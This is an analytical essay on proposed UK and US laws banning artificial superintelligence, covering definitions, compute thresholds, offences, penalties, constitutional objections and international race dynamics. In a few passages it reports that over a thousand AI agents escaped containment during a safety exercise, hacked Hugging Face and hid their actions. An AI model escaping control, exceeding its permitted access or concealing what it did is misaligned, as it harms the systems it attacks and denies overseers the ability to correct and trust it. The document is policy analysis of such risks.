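The UK definition describes a threat to national security and leaves out intelligence. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a supporter of the bill called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". This approach has the advantage of excluding AlphaFold and a machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician but can do nothing else. It also covers an autonomous hacking system that could shut down police and army networks, however little the system knew about other subjects.

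Astra is harder to classify. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they were doing. The attack would not show that the agents were an ASI, because it neither targeted a police force nor endangered the British state. A similar attack on a police database might, if a court thought the damage to national security serious enough, but the clause does not say how serious the damage must be.

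The definition also does not require the machine to act by itself. If a gang used an ordinary model to plan crimes that the police could not trace, a prosecutor might argue that the model was able to "circumvent" the police. That reading would make the definition far too broad. The drafters could fix this easily, because they already require independent action in another part of the bill.

The definition's dependence on the state's own defences would be harder to fix. A model might be able to defeat badly protected government networks in March but not in June, after engineers had repaired them, and so stop being an ASI without having changed. A developer cannot find out whether a model meets the definition by testing the model alone, and no government will publish a list of its weaknesses.

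### Several conditions at once

S. 2938 and Aguirre's proposal both require a combination of properties, so they cover fewer machines than a definition requiring only one of them would. AlphaFold, for example, lacks autonomy and generality. Aguirre wants more systems like it, which he calls "Tool AI", and thinks they could deliver much of what people hope for from AI in medicine and science.

Astra is general and can work through long tasks without supervision, but it probably falls outside Aguirre's definition, which requires top human ability in all three properties. It comes closer to the threshold in S. 2938, which requires only that a system match people in most domains. The bill's condition about self-modification is also very loosely worded. A system meets it if it can enable software to "potentially exhibit" a capacity to change itself in ways that "could plausibly" escape control.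 Astra can write software, including software for training AI, so an official who wanted to could argue that it meets this condition.

Definitions of this kind can miss a machine that lacks one property. A system that outthinks everyone alive but only answers questions has no autonomy, so neither text covers it as it stands, though its owner might use the answers to seize power. A programmer could also connect it to a simple program that carries out each answer and requests the next step. Autonomy often depends more on that surrounding program than on the model's weights. S. 2938 allows for this by including systems that someone could "easily" modify, but it does not define "easily", and a change that takes an AI company an afternoon may be impossible for a hospital.

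Aguirre proposes graded rules for systems that come close to the prohibited kind. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had taken care, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability. The most capable systems would need extensive safety guarantees, and specialised ones would face lighter oversight. Graded rules suit a regulator, who can add duties as a system gets closer to being prohibited, better than a criminal court, where a jury has to choose between guilty and not guilty.

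### Treating warning signs as precursors

The UK and US drafters both tried to deal with the timing problem by adding precursors that appear before ASI. ControlAI's text lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can act "independently", meaning that any people involved play a nominal part, follow the system's directions or otherwise lack meaningful control.

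Testers can measure hacking skill during training, long before a machine could defeat an army. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face appear to have had this skill already. AlphaFold has none of the four. It might help a biologist make a weapon, but the biologist would direct the work.

Dangerous skills overlap with useful ones. A model that is better at finding security holes also helps the people who repair them, and better programming improves both attack and defence. The bill requires ministers to make rules about abilities that are not precursor skills but might improve them through shared techniques or knowledge. Applied strictly, those rules would cover programming and general reasoning, and therefore most progress on general-purpose models. Some supporters would welcome that, but it would go well beyond a ban on machines that could overpower the state.

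The bill also names a research goal, automated AI research, as a precursor. In this research, AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, and no person approves their aims and methods before each main stage. The reasoning is that such systems might improve one another faster than people could follow. A company could stay outside the definition by having an employee approve each stage, but the bill does not specify how carefully the employee must read the system's proposals.

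Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a similar list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" in the US bill. The list includes the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call mentions no requirement that the system act independently. Without one, the ban could cover AlphaFold, because knowing the shape of a toxin could help someone design a worse one. The deception criterion is even broader, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie.

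It is also unclear from the reporting what happens if a system has one of these characteristics. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display them. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is much milder than a ban.

### Counting operations

A limit on training compute avoids most of these arguments, because a developer can work out the number with a common approximation:

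training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of words it learns from, takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Calculating this number does not require judging how intelligent the model will be.

Drafters disagree widely about where to put the limit. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The US bill would pause work on systems at or above 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses 10²⁵, but only to presume that a model poses "systemic risk" and needs extra precautions. S. 2938 would require testing above 10²⁶. The UK bill requires ministers to list AI computing capacity as a precursor resource but sets no numerical limit.

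Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download either model. The draft treaty would make it illegal to train a new model on that scale, while the US bill would not count such a model as advanced. OpenAI has not published a figure for Astra, but the figure is almost certainly above 10²⁵, because outside estimates put GPT-4, which is more than three years older, at about 2 × 10²⁵.

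Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would do much more harm than setting it too low. That follows if the loss from ASI is enormous, but it means they based the number on caution, not on evidence of danger at 10²⁴.

Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. AlphaFold needed far less than 10²⁴ operations, but some harmless systems need more. The American company EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10²⁴ to train ESM3, a model that designs proteins. A treaty that set the limit at 10²⁴ with no exception for narrow systems would forbid a new ESM3 but allow a general-purpose chatbot trained with half as much compute.

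A limit on training also doesn't cover what happens afterwards. A finished model can often solve harder problems if its owner runs it for longer on each one, and the owner can set many copies to work together. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than a thousand agents, a number no one could have worked out from the computation used to train them. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. Aguirre therefore proposes a cap on the computation used to run a system as well as to train it.

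### How a fixed limit ages

Algorithmic progress gradually weakens any fixed limit. Researchers keep finding better methods and better data, so each year a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the saving is a factor of g each year, a small run of C₁ operations will produce what a large run of C₂ operations produces today after

t = ln(C₂/C₁) / ln(g) years.

If the limit is 10²⁴ and a current model is at 10²⁶, C₂/C₁ is 100. The wait is then about 4.2 years if g is 3 and about 2.6 years if g is 6. The table also includes a slower rate and two other gaps.

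| Yearly saving (g) | Until 10²⁴ does the work of 10²⁵ today | Until 10²⁴ does the work of 10²⁶ today | Until 10²² does the work of 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 7.8 years | 15.7 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |

If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year, then within about four years of a treaty limiting training to 10²⁴ operations, developers could legally build a model as capable as one that S. 2938 would subject to testing today.

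Nobody knows g precisely. An early estimate, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI, 2020), found that the training compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

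More recent estimates tend to be higher. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, informally estimated a saving of about fourfold a year. He sees unpublished research but also sells AI. A sixfold yearly saving is just outside the interval that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave, so it is better to treat it as a fast case than as the expected one.

A single average rate of progress may be misleading in any case. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained older and newer designs at several sizes. They concluded that most of the gain since 2012 came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Small models had improved much more slowly than the average implied. If that pattern continues, a limit of 10²² will become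 outdated more slowly than a limit of 10²⁴. But a single new design could invalidate years of calculation, and AI systems that do research might speed up progress.

Lawmakers can lower the limit as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, they would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ operations to about 10²² within roughly four years to hold capability steady. Small organisations could easily break a limit that low. Sixteen H100 chips, which are specialised AI processors, cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Running at half their rated speed, they would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only two weeks to perform 10²². Inspectors would therefore have to watch many more people as the limit fell. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, so that the limit could fall more slowly.

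The procedure for changing the limit also matters. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. With a divided Congress, the limit could easily go out of date before that happened. The draft treaty would let the parties change the thresholds after it came into force. That is faster, but a developer who had planned a two-year project around the old number might find the project illegal halfway through.

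### Clear enough to obey

American courts can strike down a criminal law if people cannot know in advance what it forbids. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court objected to wording so vague that people of ordinary intelligence would have to guess at its meaning. People trying to obey a vague law may break it by accident. Vagueness also lets officials choose whom to prosecute, which is a particular worry when the defendants would be a few rich companies with political friends and enemies.

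*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the closest warning for the drafters of an ASI ban. The Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk" of injury to others. Judges had to imagine an ordinary example of each crime and estimate how risky it was, and they kept reaching different answers. But the Court did not object in general to laws under which a jury decides whether the defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

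That distinction suggests that a capability definition would be easiest to defend in court once a machine exists and testers can tell a jury what it did. It would be hardest to defend when prosecutors want to stop a machine that is still in training, which is when a ban most needs it, because the jury would have to imagine what the finished system could do to humanity. A compute limit does not have this weakness, because a company planning a run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations knows that it is below a limit of 10²⁵.

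The European Convention on Human Rights requires criminal offences to be clear. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can declare that it breaches the Convention. They accept broad standards if people can apply them. Dangerous driving, for example, means driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver. ControlAI's text has a similar test for precursor skills, under which an improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it "a meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. Most jurors have spent years in cars, and drivers have to pass an official test of competence, but AI testing is much newer, and experts often disagree about what a better score means. The bill would allow ministers to publish thresholds as evidence of a material improvement, but a court would not have to treat them as conclusive, so a developer who stayed below every threshold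 could still be guilty.

Parts of the draft are unclear because of incorrect cross-references. The subsection that defines "material autonomy" refers to itself instead of the previous subsection, and the clause on penalties for ignoring safety precautions cites the wrong subsection. Parliamentary drafters would correct these errors quickly.

The UK already has a criminal law that defines its target by effect. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 forbids people to supply substances that can alter a person's mental state, with exceptions such as alcohol and caffeine. Parliament chose this approach because chemists kept inventing drugs that were not on the list of banned substances. Even so, ministers assumed that the Act covered "poppers", a group of inhaled drugs, until their own experts advised that it did not. People had used poppers for decades, and any laboratory could buy them. Officials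 applying a capability definition to an unfinished AI system would have neither advantage. A criminal ban would therefore be safer if the offence were exceeding a compute limit, and a regulator used the capability definition to decide when to lower that limit.

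## Turning the ban into offences and penalties

The UK bill instead bases its offences on what a system can do, and uses computing capacity only to decide whom officials should watch. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the campaign group had support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg. A full draft existed by May 2026, and Sobel introduced his bill in September. The September bill's definition of ASI, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities", which makes no practical difference. However, the offences and penalties in the May draft may have changed before September.

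### Watching, limiting and forbidding precursors

ControlAI's draft divides precursors into resources, skills and "accelerants", and the rules get stricter in that order.

Computing capacity is the only resource the Home Secretary would have to list, and owning AI chips would stay legal. But the Home Secretary could designate firms that make or supply computing capacity, giving priority to the largest. Those firms would have to record who their customers are, how much capacity each one gets and, as far as they know, what the customer uses it for. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was using its chips to commit an offence, much as banks already have to report suspected money laundering.

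The Home Secretary would write precautions that developers must follow for the precursor skills, such as hacking and manipulation. Developers would have to filter material that teaches these skills out of their training data and make sure that training does not reward the skills. Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces the risk and why the rules go no further than necessary. Breaking the rules without a reasonable excuse would be an offence punishable by a fine, up to a maximum set by the Home Secretary.

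Automated AI research is the only accelerant, or restricted research goal, that the draft names. Intentionally pursuing it would be a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, the same as for building ASI. Prosecutors would not have to show that the research succeeded or created any danger.

This offence is too broad for such a sentence. For about a decade, researchers have used programs that test thousands of designs for a small neural network and keep the best one, with no person approving each step. This work arguably fits the offence's wording, although nobody thinks a slightly better image classifier threatens the state. Adding a minimum amount of computation to the offence would exclude most such work.

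### Intention and recklessness

A person can commit the main building offence intentionally or recklessly. The intentional offence covers work designed to develop ASI or to help develop it. Under the draft, any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as help. The defendant need not have wanted ASI or even believed it was possible.

The draft rules out three defences to this charge: that the work was meant to bring benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, and that it was a side project of other research. A scientist who hoped to cure Alzheimer's disease could not ask a jury to weigh that hope against the danger, because Parliament would already have made that judgment.

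Voluntary codes are excluded because a company could write itself an exemption if following its own code were a defence. In the American campaign, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and accuses the companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises.

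Recklessness requires a substantial risk that the work could develop ASI or help to develop it. The defendant must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. The rule against pleading benefits does not apply to recklessness, so a defendant could argue that the likely benefits made the risk reasonable.

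Prosecutors would struggle to prove how close an unfinished project had come to ASI, so the draft requires the court to presume a substantial risk whenever the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or was materially connected with one. To help prove fault, the draft also treats a developer as reckless, unless there is evidence to the contrary, if they breached the Home Secretary's precautions and the breach was materially connected with the risk.

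### A model that gets better at hacking

Suppose a London company with a worldwide turnover of £2 billion trains a new general-purpose model. Its previous model, working alone, broke into 20 of 100 test networks, and the new one breaks into 55. An expert would almost certainly call that a meaningful increase in a precursor skill. Whether the company has committed a crime depends on how the increase came about.

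| What the company did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Trained the model to break into networks, so that banks could test their defences | Guilty of the intentional offence. The benefit to banks is no defence |
| Trained it to write software, and did not filter the data as the rules required | Probably guilty of recklessness |
| Trained it to write software and followed the rules, but ignored an engineer's warning about hacking | Could go either way |
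| Trained it to write software, followed the rules, stopped when tests showed the increase, and reported it | Probably no conviction |

The bank example shows that the intentional offence would stop useful work by security companies, which attack their clients' networks to find weaknesses before criminals do. These companies could still build an automated attacker if a person directed the important steps, because the system would then not be acting "independently".

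If the company followed the rules but ignored a warning, the court would still presume that there was a substantial risk. The prosecution would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have stopped. The court would have to consider the warning and any extra precautions, but only those meant to prevent an ASI. For example, filtering more data than the rules required would help the company, but building a secure bunker to contain a finished ASI would not.

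The draft requires the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme within six months, so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from reporting accidents. People would be protected only if they had taken prescribed measures beforehand.

Models that are better at programming tend to be better at hacking, so nearly every new frontier model could trigger the presumption of risk. Most cases would then depend on how strict the precautions are. Lenient precautions would let development continue much as before, while strict ones could stop it without any further vote on a ban.

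### Life sentences, fines and destroyed models

If a jury convicted the company, the court could fine it £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For this company, that is £200 million. The £18 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below £180 million, including start-ups with no revenue. Parliament used the same two figures in the Online Safety Act 2023. If the company carried on, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about £274,000.

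A company that expected ASI to earn it hundreds of billions of pounds might treat these fines as a business expense, but its managers could not treat prison that way. The maximum sentence is life for anyone who builds, deploys or operates an ASI, and for anyone who takes part in or is partly responsible for another person's offence. In sentencing, the court would have to consider how senior the offender was and whether they had tried to reduce the risk or cooperated with the authorities.

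A junior engineer could face the same charge as the chief executive. To escape conviction, the engineer would have to show that they did not intend to take part in the forbidden work, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Someone who suspected the truth and stayed in the job might be unable to show the last two. The draft would protect staff who report offences in good faith, which gives them a strong reason to speak up early.

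After a conviction, the court would have to order the government to seize the weights, data, specialised software, hardware and research records connected with the offence, along with every copy. The court would then have to order them destroyed unless investigators needed them. Destroying the weights matters more than the fine, because a convicted company could otherwise sell them or resume training.

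This rule may have a gap. It covers items used in developing or running "an ASI system". A company convicted only of improving a model's hacking ability might argue that its model was nowhere near an ASI, so the court had no power to destroy it. The drafters included "partially trained models", which suggests they wanted to cover unfinished work, but they should say so explicitly. The hardware rule also needs attention, because many developers rent their chips from companies that may know nothing about the offence.

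These penalties all apply after an offence, so the powers most likely to stop an ASI in time are administrative. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a system without letting the company watch or keep the test questions, which would make it harder for the company to train the model to pass. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction to stop work, without an offence or a trial, if a precursor skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. A direction could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons.

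The draft applies only to activities of which a substantial part takes place in the UK. Organisational work counts, so a company could not avoid the law by managing a project from London and renting computers in Norway, but it could by moving the whole project abroad.

### The American bill

The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies more on a regulator. According to Stan, its pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and Roll Call reports that they would have to submit plans before starting development.

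The condition for ending the pause gives a lot of power to whoever controls appointments and funding. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the department. A president who opposed the pause could quickly fill the posts with people who would write weak rules. A fixed end date, which Congress could vote to extend, would be harder to manipulate.

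Under Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, "any person or entity" that tried to break or get round the bans would be punished. People would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves the company. Tom's Guide describes more specific penalties in the bill itself. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals with no company behind them, would face prison if they recklessly broke the law. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved.

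On that description, an ordinary engineer at an AI company would be safer under the American bill than under the British draft. It is less clear whether losing authorisation would dissolve the company. State governments create most American corporations, so a company that lost its federal AI charter might survive and sell something else. The difference between losing the charter and being dissolved would be small for OpenAI, which does little besides AI, but Google would still have its search engine and advertising business.

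The sponsors describe the 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, because since 2004 federal law has set a minimum of 25 years for making or possessing an atomic weapon without authority. Proof also differs, because experts can identify an atomic bomb by its materials and design but may disagree about whether a model is superintelligent.

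The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. It would also supervise the destruction of any ASI. Some people whose work the bill would restrict support it. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

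### Forbidding the buildings instead

A legislature could avoid arguments about intelligence and intention by restricting the data centers where companies train and run AI. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, six months before the bill to ban ASI. He announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

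S. 4214 would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, including finishing those already half built. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers, whatever the computers are used for. El Capitan, the liquid-cooled machine that the US government uses to simulate nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts. The bill does not exempt it, so the government could not upgrade it.

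Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth, and protect electricity customers, the climate and local communities. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. These conditions have little legal force because one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later one could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

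The bill would also prohibit exports of computer chips for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. Because the United States would not yet have those laws itself, few if any countries would qualify at first, and even close allies would lose access to American chips.

A construction site is much easier to detect than a secret training run, and a builder can tell whether a site exceeds 20 megawatts. But the bill lets existing computers keep running. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of cooling and networking, so a 20-megawatt data centre can run about 14,000 of them. Those chips, at half their rated speed, would perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over two weeks. Companies could therefore keep training systems above the ASI bill's threshold, and algorithmic progress would make each run more productive.

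S. 4214 would also limit ordinary uses, since the same data centres run existing models for customers and train new ones. This appears to be partly the aim, because the end of the moratorium depends on union jobs and electricity bills, which would be irrelevant to someone worried only about loss of control. Those conditions may attract more supporters, but they could also keep the moratorium in place after the safety problem has been solved, or lead to a political bargain that ends it before then.

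### Speech, property and guilt

A company could argue in an American court that a ban on building models violates its freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The claim is weaker for model weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument or an explanation. The company might instead argue that training a system is a way of deciding what it will express. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Higher courts have not settled the question.

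Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, since the order targeted the program's function rather than any idea it expressed. Such a restriction must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing a machine from overthrowing the government would surely qualify as a substantial interest. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court also gave weight to Congress's predictions about national security, which would help the government defend a law based on a forecast.

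The argument is stronger against rules about what a system might say. The American list of precursor characteristics includes the ability to deceive people, and a ban on that basis comes closer to regulating content. The British drafters anticipated this problem, so their definition of manipulation excludes persuading people to do something that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression, such as joining a peaceful protest.

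Owners could also demand compensation. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when Kansas banned alcohol, because the state was preventing a harmful use, not taking the brewery for itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required payment when the government physically took part of a farmer's raisin crop. An order to destroy a model would resemble *Mugler* because the government would gain nothing it could use, but the owner would lose the property itself, as in *Horne*.

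Forfeiture after a conviction is a punishment, so the owner would have to argue that it was excessive. The claim for compensation is strongest when a company trained a model lawfully and a new law then made it illegal to keep. American legislatures cannot punish the earlier training retroactively, but they can forbid the company to keep running the model. A government could compensate owners, as Britain did when it banned handguns in 1997 and paid for the guns people surrendered. Paying for a frontier model would cost far more, but it would give the owner less reason to hide a copy.

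The objection about guilt is the most serious for the British draft. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords decided that people are reckless about damaging property only if they know of the risk and unreasonably take it. ControlAI's draft would also convict someone who failed to give the risk proper thought, which is closer to carelessness. Parliament can define recklessness differently, and gross negligence manslaughter already carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. But that crime requires a death, while a developer could break the AI law without harming anyone.

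The presumption of risk makes this worse. The draft allows evidence to the contrary where precautions were broken, but does not provide for it where a precursor skill has improved. Read literally, the clause on precursor skills could prevent a defendant from proving that a project was harmless. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights held that criminal presumptions must stay within reasonable limits and respect the rights of the defence. British judges would probably interpret the clause to let the defendant challenge the presumption, but Parliament could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

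Supporters of the bill could reply that the law has to punish people for creating the risk of human extinction, because nobody will be able to hold a trial afterwards. That is a good reason to allow prosecution before any harm occurs, but it does not justify a life sentence for carelessness, because inspections and emergency directions can stop a careless developer too. The heaviest penalties would be easier to defend if the draft reserved them for people who knew about the danger.

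In the American bill, recklessness would ordinarily mean consciously ignoring a serious risk, unless the bill defines it otherwise. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man could not be guilty of possessing an unregistered machine gun unless he knew that his rifle could fire automatically. A developer prosecuted over an ASI could similarly claim not to have known what the model could do. A recklessness standard would still cover a developer who had deliberately avoided running tests, but not one who had tested the model in good faith and missed what it could do.

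### Where the bills stand

Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Three days later, 70 or more members wrote to the prime minister. According to Stan, they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government has refused to support the bill, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

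According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the House of Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November. That date was a Friday, when private members' bills compete for a few hours of debate. If time runs out before members reach a bill, a single objection can stop it from going forward that day. Sobel expects his bill to force the government to face the danger, which it could do even without becoming law.

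In the United States, the bill to ban ASI is reportedly numbered S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. If this bill and S. 4214 lapse in January 2027, any member could reintroduce them in the new Congress, but each would get a new number, return to committee and need its supporters to sign on again. When reintroducing them, Sanders and Casar could also rewrite the definitions and add a way to end the pause if the department never opens.

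Donald Trump will still be president, and he has resisted calls for greater oversight of AI. If he vetoed the bill, its supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. Not every group that worries about superintelligence supports the bill yet. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the problem seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

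## Making a ban hold across countries

If Congress or Parliament passed one of these bills, developers in other countries could keep working. Opponents of a national ban therefore argue that it would only mean a rival, perhaps a less careful one, builds the system instead.

Whether they are right depends on three probabilities. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if companies at home build ASI, s the probability that a rival builds it instead once they stop, and r the probability that the rival's machine causes a catastrophe. A ban in one country lowers the risk only if

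s × r < p.

Suppose p is 10% and a rival has an 80% chance of building the machine instead. If the rival is as careful as the companies at home, the ban lowers the risk to 8%. If the rival's machine has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the ban raises the risk to 12%.

This condition favors the opponents because it assumes that no rival would build ASI if companies at home did. If a rival would build one either way, and each ASI carried a 10% risk, the total risk would be 19% without the ban and 10% with it. The gap would be smaller if the owners of the first ASI could use it to stop or contain the second.

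A ban that cannot prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI) may still delay it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for matching the best existing models, and it is unclear how much longer it would take to build ASI.

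Donald Trump claims a longer lead over China, "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He gives the lead as a reason not to slow down, but if he is right, an American pause would give researchers at least twice as much time as Scher and colleagues think. The time is only useful if researchers make progress and the rival uses their results. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a six-month delay cuts a 10% risk to about 9.5%.

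### Two countries, two choices

Governments also care about who owns a working ASI. Suppose two countries can each race to build ASI or stop. The country that builds a working ASI first gains 100 units, and the other loses 50 because it falls under the winner's power. In a catastrophe, each loses 400. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but they also cut corners, which raises the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points.

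If racing alone carries a 10% risk, the country that races has an expected score of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50, and the country that stopped has an expected score of 0.9 × (−50) − 0.1 × 400 = −85. The table lists the expected scores for two levels of risk, with country A's first.

| Country A | Country B | Racing alone carries a 10% risk | Racing alone carries a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
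| Races | Stops | 50, −85 | −50, −155 |
| Stops | Races | −85, 50 | −155, −50 |
| Races | Races | −60, −60 | −145, −145 |

At a 10% risk, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing gives it 50 rather than 0 if the other stops, and −60 rather than −85 if the other races. Both therefore race and end up with −60, although they could both have had 0 by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 30% risk, a country prefers to stop if the other stops, because racing alone would give it −50, but it still prefers to race if the other races. Racing alone and stopping together are equally good for a country at a 20% risk, which is the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a catastrophe.

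Inspections would reassure both sides if their leaders thought the risk was 30%. In this example, stopping becomes the better choice once a government thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival has stopped. If losing the race set the government back 100 units instead of 50, that threshold would rise to about 38%.

If leaders think the risk is 10%, a country that knows its rival has stopped can still gain 50 units by cheating, so a treaty needs penalties as well as reassurance. If inspectors would catch 60% of secret projects in time, the penalty would have to exceed 33 units. One unconvinced government is also enough to start a race. If country A thinks the risk is the lower figure and country B thinks it is the higher one, A will race whatever B does, and B will race in response.

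In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams that could move faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, the danger grew with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they knew about one another's abilities. Governments that revealed how close they were to ASI without agreeing to stop might therefore increase the risk.

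### Limits on training, chips and research

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025. It has 15 articles, and they describe the numbers in it as best guesses. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. Scher and colleagues gave these two countries control because they lead in AI and could persuade or pressure most others to join, and because a small council can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the inspections.

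Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to show inspectors all the code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A Brazilian laboratory training a translation model in this range would need permission from representatives of two foreign governments.

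The technical body could monitor these medium-sized runs to see whether models were becoming more capable for the same amount of computation, and lower the limits if they were. It could also allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, so a protein model like ESM3 might be allowed. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would count as trying to build ASI, so other governments would not have to prove the developer's intent.

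The draft has a separate rule for existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations each, and the public can download many of them. Nobody could stop people from using their copies, so the rule instead limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations.

The rules on chips are meant to make these limits enforceable. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to declared sites that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because very few individuals own that many and 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, even in a low-precision number format that doubles their speed.

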